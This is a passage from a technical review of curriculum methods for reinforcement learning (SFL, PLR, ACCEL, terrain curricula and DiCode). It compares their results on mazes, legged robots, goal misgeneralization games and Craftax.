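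This evidence comes from one agent in one environment, and the even spread of solve rates is artificial, because the agent would already have mastered most levels in an ordinary random sample. But the contents of the stores are consistent with this evidence. The next table shows averages over training from three runs of each method.

| Levels | Mean solve rate | Median solve rate | Mean learnability |
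|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All random levels that SFL sampled | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The levels in PLR's store were hardly more learnable than random ones. PLR had apparently filtered out many levels that the agent never solves, which raised the mean solve rate, but had not found the levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

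Scoring levels by something close to true regret worked much better. In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues trained agents only on solvable levels and gave each level the score 1 − p, where p is the solve rate. This "oracle" was the only method to match SFL on both the worst sampled levels and a hand-designed test set. It depends on knowing which levels are solvable. With the same score but no such filter, the teacher favoured impossible levels and the agents did poorly.

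### How SFL chooses levels

Rutherford and colleagues took SFL's score, p(1 − p), from earlier work on curricula. They interpreted p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

| Solve rate p | SFL's score p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p, if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
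| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

SFL and a regret-maximising teacher differ most in how they treat levels the agent almost never solves. SFL skips these levels, so it avoids impossible ones without having to test for solvability. However, it also skips hard but solvable levels unless practice on other levels improves the agent enough to solve them more often.

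The method alternates between searching and training. In the single-robot task:

1. The current agent plays 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, without learning.
2. SFL keeps the 100 levels with the highest scores.
3. The agent trains for 50 updates on levels drawn evenly from those 100.
4. SFL discards the set and searches again.

For Minigrid mazes, the standard UED test, the search covers 25,000 levels and keeps 1,000, and unfiltered random levels make up half of each training batch. With the robot, training only on selected levels worked better. The results therefore differ between the two environments on whether an agent should also learn from random levels, which is the question behind PLR⊥.

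To test how much the exact shape of the score matters, Rutherford and colleagues gave every level with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 the same score. This did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat all the existing UED methods, both with the single robot and in XLand-Minigrid, a game with changing rules. Much of SFL's advantage therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves. Moving the score's peak from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave slightly better results with the robot, but moving it to 0.99 gave poor ones.

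"No Regrets" also replaces MaxMC with the learnability score in PLR and ACCEL. This improved results, which supports the paper's view that the scores are the main weakness of those methods. SFL still did better with the same score, so its way of searching for levels must also help.

### Results in four environments

The comparisons used ten training runs per method in Minigrid and the single-robot task, and five in the other two. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the underlying learning algorithm for DR and used those settings for every method. By their count, tuning SFL for the robot took 60 runs, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain SFL's lead. They ran a plain version of ACCEL, which also learns from new levels, as PLR does, and a "robust" version, which, like PLR⊥, does not.

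In Minigrid with up to 60 walls, most methods scored about the same on eight hand-designed mazes and solved more than 99% of the random mazes on average. The methods' scores differed on each agent's worst mazes, where SFL did clearly better than the others.

With a single robot, average solve rates were again close together, and SFL led over a wide range of α. On the hand-designed levels, SFL tied with the oracle and beat the other methods. In the harder four-robot version, PLR and ACCEL failed to beat DR, and SFL beat all three on the worst levels, on random levels as a whole and on hand-designed levels.

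XLand-Minigrid, the fourth environment, has three million sets of rules and goals that the agent must work out by trial and error. SFL outperformed PLR and DR on both CVaR and average return. ACCEL could not be tested because the training tasks come from a fixed database and cannot be edited.

Each table cell gives the number of levels, out of 10,000, on which SFL scored in a higher ten-point band than the rival method, then the number on which it scored in a lower band (own calculation from the published grids).

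| SFL compared with | Minigrid | One robot | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 300 / 51 | 568 / 39 | 2,262 / 89 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 125 / 89 | 317 / 50 | 2,510 / 90 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 118 / 87 | 484 / 37 | 4,703 / 13 |
| PLR⊥ | 123 / 92 | – | – |

With robots, SFL did better in almost every case where the methods differed. In Minigrid, its advantage over the replay methods was slight. SFL's average solve rate was below 50% on 8 of the 10,000 mazes and PLR's on 9, so it was rare for most of either method's agents to fail the same maze. SFL's lead in CVaR there probably comes from failures that vary between training runs, which an average over ten runs hides. For example, if one agent in ten always fails a maze and the others always solve it, the average is still 90%.

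The size of SFL's lead also depends on the number of walls. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, all methods scored very similarly on their worst mazes, and PLR⊥ and robust ACCEL did slightly better than SFL at low α. With the robot, SFL kept its lead when the maximum density of obstacles was halved. Rutherford and colleagues explain that even a sparse map can require difficult steering, whereas a maze with few walls is easy.

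The grid that compares SFL with the oracle shows an oddly small overlap. SFL had 203 levels that it solved less than 90% of the time and the oracle had 165, but only 4 levels are in both groups. About 3 would overlap by chance if the two groups were unrelated. SFL and DR share 172 such levels, where chance would give 12 (own calculation). Hard levels should be hard for both SFL and the oracle, so the two may have been tested on different samples, or in a different order. The totals still support the claim that SFL and the oracle are about equally good, but the small overlap is not good evidence that they fail on different kinds of level.

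### The cost of the search

In Minigrid, each SFL search takes 50 million simulation steps, and the 100 updates that follow take 6.6 million (own calculation). SFL therefore runs more than eight times as many steps as DR for the same number of updates.

SFL's search adds little time on a fast simulator. A Minigrid run took 28 minutes with either method, because the graphics processor runs thousands of mazes at once and the search involves no learning. With a single robot, SFL took 46 minutes and DR took 42. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates in the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid tests to keep the comparison fair. They made no such adjustment with four robots, where an SFL run took 25 hours and an ACCEL run took 18 on the same type of processor. On a slow simulator or real hardware, the search would take up most of the run time, and none of these results show that SFL would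 still lead if the methods used the same number of steps.

The original SFL also requires deterministic environments with yes-or-no outcomes. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns across repeated attempts.

### What a random sample can miss

The 10,000 test levels come from the same random generator as the training levels, so the test measures how often and how badly an agent fails on familiar kinds of levels, not how well it handles new kinds.

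The sample also does not reach the worst levels in Θ. In a sample of 10,000 levels, a type that makes up one in 10,000 random draws has a 37% chance of not appearing, and a type that makes up one in a million has a 99% chance (own calculation). Layouts such as Four Rooms are far rarer than that. The test therefore misses levels that the minimax regret guarantee covers, and an agent with a high CVaR can still fail completely on many unsampled levels.

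The sample has to include only solvable levels, because if more than 1% of random levels were impossible, every method would score zero at α = 1%. This requires a way to check whether a level is solvable. In a maze, a program can search for a route from start to goal. For levels with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked each robot's route separately, so the robots may not all be able to get through some of the levels counted as solvable. No such check exists for legged robots, so Gilewicz and colleagues count terrain as solvable if at least one trained agent, from any method, crossed it. The score therefore depends on which methods were compared.

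Rutherford and colleagues introduced this test in the same paper as SFL, the method that does best on it, and they had seen that the usual Minigrid mazes barely separate the methods. Their argument for the test is still sound, because hand-designed mazes are arbitrary and UED methods are claimed to improve the worst case. SFL also led on the designed sets in both robot tasks. But in Minigrid it leads only under the new measure, so results from other experiments are more valuable.

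### Later uses of the test

Monette and colleagues reused the protocol in 2025, with ten runs per method. Three of the researchers had worked on SFL, so this was not an independent check, though they had no obvious reason to understate SFL's results. In Minigrid, SFL no longer led. The group's own method, NCC, learns how often to sample each stored level. With exact regret as the score, it did much better on the worst mazes than any other method.

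This fits the 2024 finding that regret works when a program can compute it. However, Monette and colleagues also tried exact regret in PLR and saw no improvement over MaxMC, which fits that finding less well. If poor estimates were PLR's only problem in the mazes, exact regret should have helped. How a method samples its stored levels seems to matter too, and NCC's success may be due as much to its sampling as to its score.

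In XLand-Minigrid, where exact regret is unavailable, NCC improved considerably on earlier methods, but only when it used learnability, the score from SFL. Its worst-case results there roughly matched its average ones. Learnability therefore worked better in NCC than in SFL itself. SFL was also slow, taking over 9 hours per run, compared with 3.5 for NCC with learnability and 2.7 for DR. Monette and colleagues left out the single-robot task because scores there were already close to the maximum.

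They also extended learnability beyond yes-or-no outcomes. The new score is

s(θ) = σ(θ) · N(μ(θ) | μ, σ²),

where μ(θ) and σ(θ) are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on level θ. N is the height of a bell curve centred on μ, the average return over all stored levels, with variance σ². The spread of returns alone was not enough, because in several environments it was also high on levels where the agent did very badly. The bell curve lowers the score of levels far from the average. In Craftax, a survival game with many partial rewards, SFL and NCC with this score performed about equally well, and both beat PLR with MaxMC.

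Among the 2026 papers, the one by Gilewicz and colleagues applies the worst-case measure to legged robots. Learnability trailed the leading method by 5 to 33 points on four of the five robots, although they used it in a PLR⊥ store without SFL's large searches. Mead and colleagues returned to hand-designed mazes for their main tests, and PLR using their MNA estimate did much better than SFL once the mazes required a key. They suggest that an episode's final outcome contains too little information when only a small share of levels requires an extra skill. MNA also needs far fewer trial episodes than a solve rate does, but how it compares with SFL on the worst of 10,000 sampled levels is still unknown.

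## Do the gains appear on new tasks?

Researchers developed most UED methods on mazes, racing tracks and a two-legged walker, and later papers mostly use the same tests. A teacher that makes agents more robust should also help on tasks that weren't used to design it. The largest test of this so far uses simulated four-legged robots.

### Five robots and eight terrain numbers

Gilewicz and colleagues trained five robots with each of fourteen curricula, using five seeds per pairing, for a total of 350 runs. One robot, W01-TEK, comes from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The others are models of Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. The robots walk without an image or map of the ground. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point, relative to its size.

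Eight numbers and a random seed describe each terrain. The lengths below are scaled to the size of the robot.

| Feature | What the numbers set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps | Height; distance between bumps | 0 to 10 cm; 20 cm to 1 m |
| Slope | Angle | 20° down to 18° up |
| Stairs | Step height; step width | 8 cm down to 5 cm up; 15 to 60 cm |
| Gaps | Width | 0 to 6 cm |
| Blocks | Height; size | 0 to 6 cm; 15 to 60 cm |

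A single factor d makes any terrain gentler by moving all eight numbers towards their values on flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d · (θ − θ_flat).

At d = 0 the ground is flat, and at d = 1 the terrain is unchanged.

The random tests use 2,048 terrains at d = 0.25, the same terrains at d = 0.5, and another 2,048 at full difficulty. The held-out suite has seven families of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks. Each family comes in four strengths, with 64 examples of each strength, for a total of 1,792 terrains. The suite includes two kinds of out-of-distribution terrain. For example, its downward stairs all lie within the training range, but random sampling would almost never produce stairs alone. Its upward stairs have steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm, and the 6 and 8 cm steps lie outside Θ.

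Every method had the same budget of simulation steps, 300 million for W01-TEK and 1 billion for the other robots. The budget includes the steps that replay methods use for scoring, so on Go1 the ACCEL agent learned from only 786 million of its 1 billion steps. It excludes the steps taken by PAIRED's second student, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the other methods.

### Easy terrain without a teacher

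On the two-legged walker, only ACCEL had an easy start, so Gilewicz and colleagues added two controls to separate the effect of the easy start from the effect of choosing levels well. DR-easy trains only on random terrain at d = 0.1, the same setting ACCEL uses to generate new levels. DR-mixed draws a random d between 0 and 1 for each terrain. Neither control adjusts the terrain to the robot's performance. DR-easy is stricter than a control that only starts easy, because its terrain never gets harder.

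The results for Go1 show why the controls matter. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Training terrain | Random, d = 0.25 | Random, full difficulty | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | Full difficulty | 34.9 | 3.9 | 30.2 |
| DR-easy | d = 0.1 | 61.6 | 13.2 | 38.6 |
| DR-mixed | Random d | 61.2 | 15.8 | 42.5 |
| PLR⊥ | Full difficulty, chosen by estimated regret | 45.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
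| ACCEL | Easy terrain plus edits, chosen by estimated regret | 53.7 | 16.0 | 45.1 |

On random terrain at d = 0.25, ACCEL beats DR by 18.8 points, but DR-easy beats DR by 26.7. Easy terrain alone is therefore enough to explain ACCEL's gain, and ACCEL's choice of levels brings no visible benefit on this test. DR-easy is also close to the maximum success rate, which is only about 70% because some commands make the Go1 walk in a curve, and it then may not get far enough even if it follows them perfectly.

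On held-out terrain, ACCEL outscores DR by 14.9 points, and DR-easy outscores DR by 8.4. ACCEL therefore leads DR-easy by 6.5 points, a gain that drawing easy terrain does not explain. This difference is significant with five seeds (p ≈ 0.001, own calculation). ACCEL leads DR-mixed by only 2.6 points, which is borderline significant.

Plain DR does worse than DR-easy even at full difficulty, the distribution it trains on. It solves 3.9% of those terrains, while DR-easy solves 13.2% without ever having trained on such terrain. Lack of practice could explain plain DR's result on the d = 0.25 test, since only about one full-difficulty terrain in a thousand is as mild in its slope, bumps, stairs, gaps and blocks (own calculation), but it can't explain the result at full difficulty. The DR robots did learn to walk, succeeding on flat ground 65.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the DR-easy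 robots. Robots probably learn little from very hard terrain because most attempts on it end the same way.

A win over DR therefore means less here than it did in the mazes, where DR was a reasonable stand-in for training without a teacher. Full-difficulty DR is a weak baseline, and a researcher can nearly double its score by changing one number.

### What the choice of levels adds

PLR⊥ draws the same random terrain as DR, so comparing the two isolates the effect of selection. At d = 0.25, PLR⊥ beats DR by 11.0 points on Go1 (p = 0.002) and 12.6 on Barkour (p = 0.003), but shows no significant gain on the other three robots. Selection therefore helps on some robots, even though PLR⊥ makes fewer updates than DR. It may help partly by finding easier terrain, because the regret estimate used here, positive value loss, favours easier levels.

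The held-out results for all five robots, again in per cent, are more favourable to ACCEL.

| Robot | DR | DR-easy | DR-mixed | PLR⊥ | ACCEL | Terrain curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Go1 | 30.2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 24.1 | 33.4 | 27.7 |
| Barkour | 22.3 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
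| Spot | 9.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |

ACCEL beats DR-easy on every robot, by 2 to 10 points. It beats DR-mixed clearly on Go2, Barkour and Spot, narrowly on Go1, and not at all on W01-TEK (own calculation). Easy terrain explains much but not all of ACCEL's advantage over plain DR.

The remaining advantage could come from the edits, which carry ACCEL beyond d = 0.1, or from the way it scores terrain. ACCEL-LP helps separate the two because it has the same easy source and the same edits, but scores a terrain by learning progress, the change in the robot's return since its last visit to that terrain. On all five robots, its held-out results are within two points of DR-easy's and 2 to 10 points below ordinary ACCEL's (own calculation). On Go2, part of the gap to ACCEL comes from ACCEL-LP runs that never learned to walk. The edits alone therefore did not produce the gain, and the choice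 of score mattered. A newly edited terrain starts with a learning-progress score of zero, which may have kept ACCEL-LP on easy ground for longer.

However, no score was best in every setup. Learnability gave higher held-out results than estimated regret on all five robots in a PLR⊥ store, but estimated regret did better on four of the five in a version of ACCEL that also enlarges obstacles. It is therefore hard to recommend either score without saying where the levels come from.

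PAIRED did worse than PLR⊥ on random terrain on every robot except Spot. The behaviour cloning meant to fix PAIRED was as unreliable here as in the mazes and the racing game. The two-way version came first in every test on Spot but solved only 0.2% of the d = 0.25 terrain on Go2.

### A hand-made curriculum does best most often

The last column of the table above belongs to a curriculum that legged-robot researchers have used since 2021. Gilewicz and colleagues adapted it as follows:

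1. Each of 256 slots keeps one random terrain for the whole run, and starts it at a difficulty between 0 and 0.5.
2. In each round, 32 copies of the robot attempt the terrain.
3. If at least half of them succeed, d rises by 0.1.
4. Otherwise, if they cover on average less than half the distance their commands ask for, d falls by 0.1.
5. A slot that passes d = 1 moves to a random difficulty.

The method does not estimate regret or keep a store of high-scoring levels. It was still in the top group most often, in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, with ACCEL second at 11. Plain DR was in none of them, and neither was PLR⊥. (Outside Go2, the terrain curriculum varied little between seeds, so noise does not explain most of these places.)

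The terrain curriculum uses a scale of difficulty designed by people, but it is adaptive because the robot's success determines what comes next. DR-mixed is a useful comparison because it covers the same range of difficulty without responding to the robot. On Barkour, policies trained with the terrain curriculum solve 60.1% of random terrain at d = 0.25, compared with 36.4% for DR-mixed, and lead by 8.6 points on held-out terrain. The two methods perform about equally on W01-TEK and Spot. Adapting to the robot can therefore help a lot, even with a simple rule.

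The curriculum's success also weakens the idea that agents mainly need to see many different levels. Over a whole run, Go1 trains on at most 2,816 terrains with the curriculum (256 terrains at eleven difficulties) and about 104,000 with DR (own calculation). However, the curriculum needs a person to specify which changes make a terrain harder, which is easy for slopes and stairs but much harder for the walls of a maze.

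### The leader on random terrain often loses elsewhere

On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random terrain at d = 0.25 did not do best on held-out terrain.

| Robot | Best on random terrain | Best on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | Terrain curriculum, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum, 60.1% | SFL, 45.2% |

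Some of these changes are small. The terrain curriculum was statistically tied with ACCEL-LP on Go1's random terrain, and it came second to SFL on Barkour's held-out terrain. Other changes are large. ACCEL-LP dropped from first to eighth on Go1, and SFL rose from ninth to first on Barkour. DR-easy is the clearest example of the pattern. Pooled over the five robots, it is among the three best methods on random terrain at d = 0.25 but in the lower half on held-out terrain. Training on gentle terrain makes a robot good at gentle terrain, so a researcher who tested only on gentle terrain would conclude that no teacher was needed.

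These results have limits. All fourteen curricula trained the same network with a single learning algorithm, PPO. Scores on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so longer training could change the ranking. Several methods, including SFL and the terrain curriculum, are adaptations of the originals. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges using W01-TEK, and the full range was close to impossible for other robots, with no method solving more than 5% of it on Go2, Barkour or Spot. The top groups are also based on uncorrected statistical tests with only five seeds. Runs outside the PAIRED family took less than an hour each, so more seeds would have been practical.

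### Does the agent keep the intended goal?

An agent can fail on a new task because it lacks a skill, as when a robot falls on the stairs, or because it uses a skill for the wrong purpose. None of the tests so far can distinguish these failures. For example, if the goal is nearly always in the same corner of a maze during training, an agent may learn to go to that corner. When the goal is elsewhere in a new maze, such an agent will still find its way to the corner but ignore the goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they call the corner a proxy goal.

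In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether UED prevents goal misgeneralization. Their argument starts from the fact that an agent can pursue a proxy goal and lose little average return. Suppose that a share α of training levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α in average return. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce that agent.

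On the levels that separate the two goals, however, the same agent can have a regret close to 1. A teacher that maximizes regret would therefore concentrate on those levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore

Σ over θ of P(θ) · Regret(π, θ) ≤ ε

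for every distribution P over Θ. No shift in how often levels occur can cost the agent more than ε. The guarantee weakens when the agent sees only part of the level, because some regret may then be unavoidable, as in the T-shaped corridors of Beukman and colleagues.

The experiments used three games in which a mouse moves through a 13×13 grid of random walls.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary training levels | Test levels |
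|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed levels of the test type into training at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared DR with PLR⊥ and ACCEL, using two versions of regret. The practical version is the best return achieved so far on a level minus the current average. The exact version uses the best possible return, computed with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only because the games are small.

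With few separating levels in training, DR agents did well on ordinary levels and scored well by the proxy goal on the test levels, so they could still navigate but went to the wrong place. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, DR needed about 10% of the separating levels to learn the true goal. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly.

The UED methods usually needed far fewer separating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were separating, with either version of regret. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero rate tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In nearly every case, the teachers replayed separating levels much more often than random sampling would, as the theory predicts.

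When separating levels were extremely rare, most versions still learned the proxy, because a replay method can store only the levels it has drawn. ACCEL's edits did not help create new separating levels, since in the main experiments they never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish. When the edits could move it, ACCEL could learn the true goal even if the original training levels contained no separating levels.

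The other failure came from the regret estimate. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than DR when it used the practical estimate. An agent that mostly collects keys seldom gets a high return by accident when chests are scarce, so its best recorded return on such levels stays low, and so does their estimated regret. ACCEL then fills its store with variants of the wrong levels. SFL, which skips levels the agent never solves, might have the same weakness, but these experiments did not include it.

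This is some of the clearest evidence for regret-based training, because it tests a property that the theory predicts, on levels that belong to Θ. The evidence comes from small games built to produce the problem, and Michael Dennis, who led the work on PAIRED, is a co-author. It also depends on the reward being correct on the rare levels. If the reward were wrong there, a teacher that selects those levels more often would amplify the mistake.

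Unlike the agents in the experiments with hidden fruit and ice, the mouse can see what it needs to find, so changing how often the cheese lies in the corner does not mislead it.

### A survival game and written instructions

Craftax, the survival game in which Monette and colleagues compared teachers, is much richer than a maze. The agent has to gather resources, make tools, fight and descend through a series of floors. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* compares PLR, SFL, DR and an agent with no curriculum, all using the same network with memory. Each method had eight seeds and 2 billion steps, and was tested on 1,024 new worlds.

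The agent with no curriculum was the best of the four, with a mean return of 41.59. It trained in a new world every episode, which is what domain randomization usually means. The version labelled "DR" in the paper keeps a set of worlds and reuses them for a while before drawing more. Earlier work had found SFL ahead of PLR in this game, but neither beat plain random worlds here. Part of the reason may be that these teachers could choose only each world's layout. The layout does not change which tools the agent needs or how dangerous its enemies are, so choosing it does little to make the hard parts of the game easier to learn. SFL also used part of its budget for searching.

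The paper's own method, DiCode, has a language model write new training worlds as code. These worlds can give the agent better starting equipment, weaken enemies or set an intermediate goal. DiCode reached 48.55, about 17% above the agent with no curriculum. Experiments that removed parts of the method, with five seeds each, suggest which parts contributed to the gain.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
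| Full method | 48.55 |
| Worlds to build on chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model may set goals but not change the world | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent's progress | 41.12 |
| No curriculum | 41.59 |

Choosing at random which worlds to build on reduced the gain by about 30%, while removing the ability to change the world reduced it by about 80% (own calculation). As with the robots, having suitable easier levels matters more for average performance than choosing carefully among them. The choice matters more for the hardest skills. The agent trained with the full method defeated a gnome warrior, an enemy on a deeper floor, in 14.7% of episodes, compared with 0.6% when the choice was random. Without information about the agent's progress, the whole gain disappeared.

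A teacher can help most when random levels are nearly useless. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) creates such a case by pairing random grid worlds with random instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most pairs are impossible. For example, the world may have no red square, or the square may be behind a locked door whose key the agent can't reach. The agent gets a reward only for completing the whole instruction, which has up to five steps.

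Over five seeds, DR agents solved almost none of a large random sample of pairs, while PLR⊥ and ACCEL did far better and were about equal on average. ACCEL did better than PLR⊥ on the pairs where each agent did worst. Both methods also clearly beat DR on 150 hand-designed problems. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a one-step instruction also did well, so edits alone could build up the difficulty.

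These gaps are much larger than in most maze experiments, but the baseline is also unusually weak. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a simpler way to get more solvable pairs by writing instructions only about objects that are present. Their main comparison is between the teachers and DR on unrestricted pairs, with no counterpart to DR-easy. It therefore shows that a teacher can compensate for a bad source of levels, but not how well agents would have done with a better source and no teacher.
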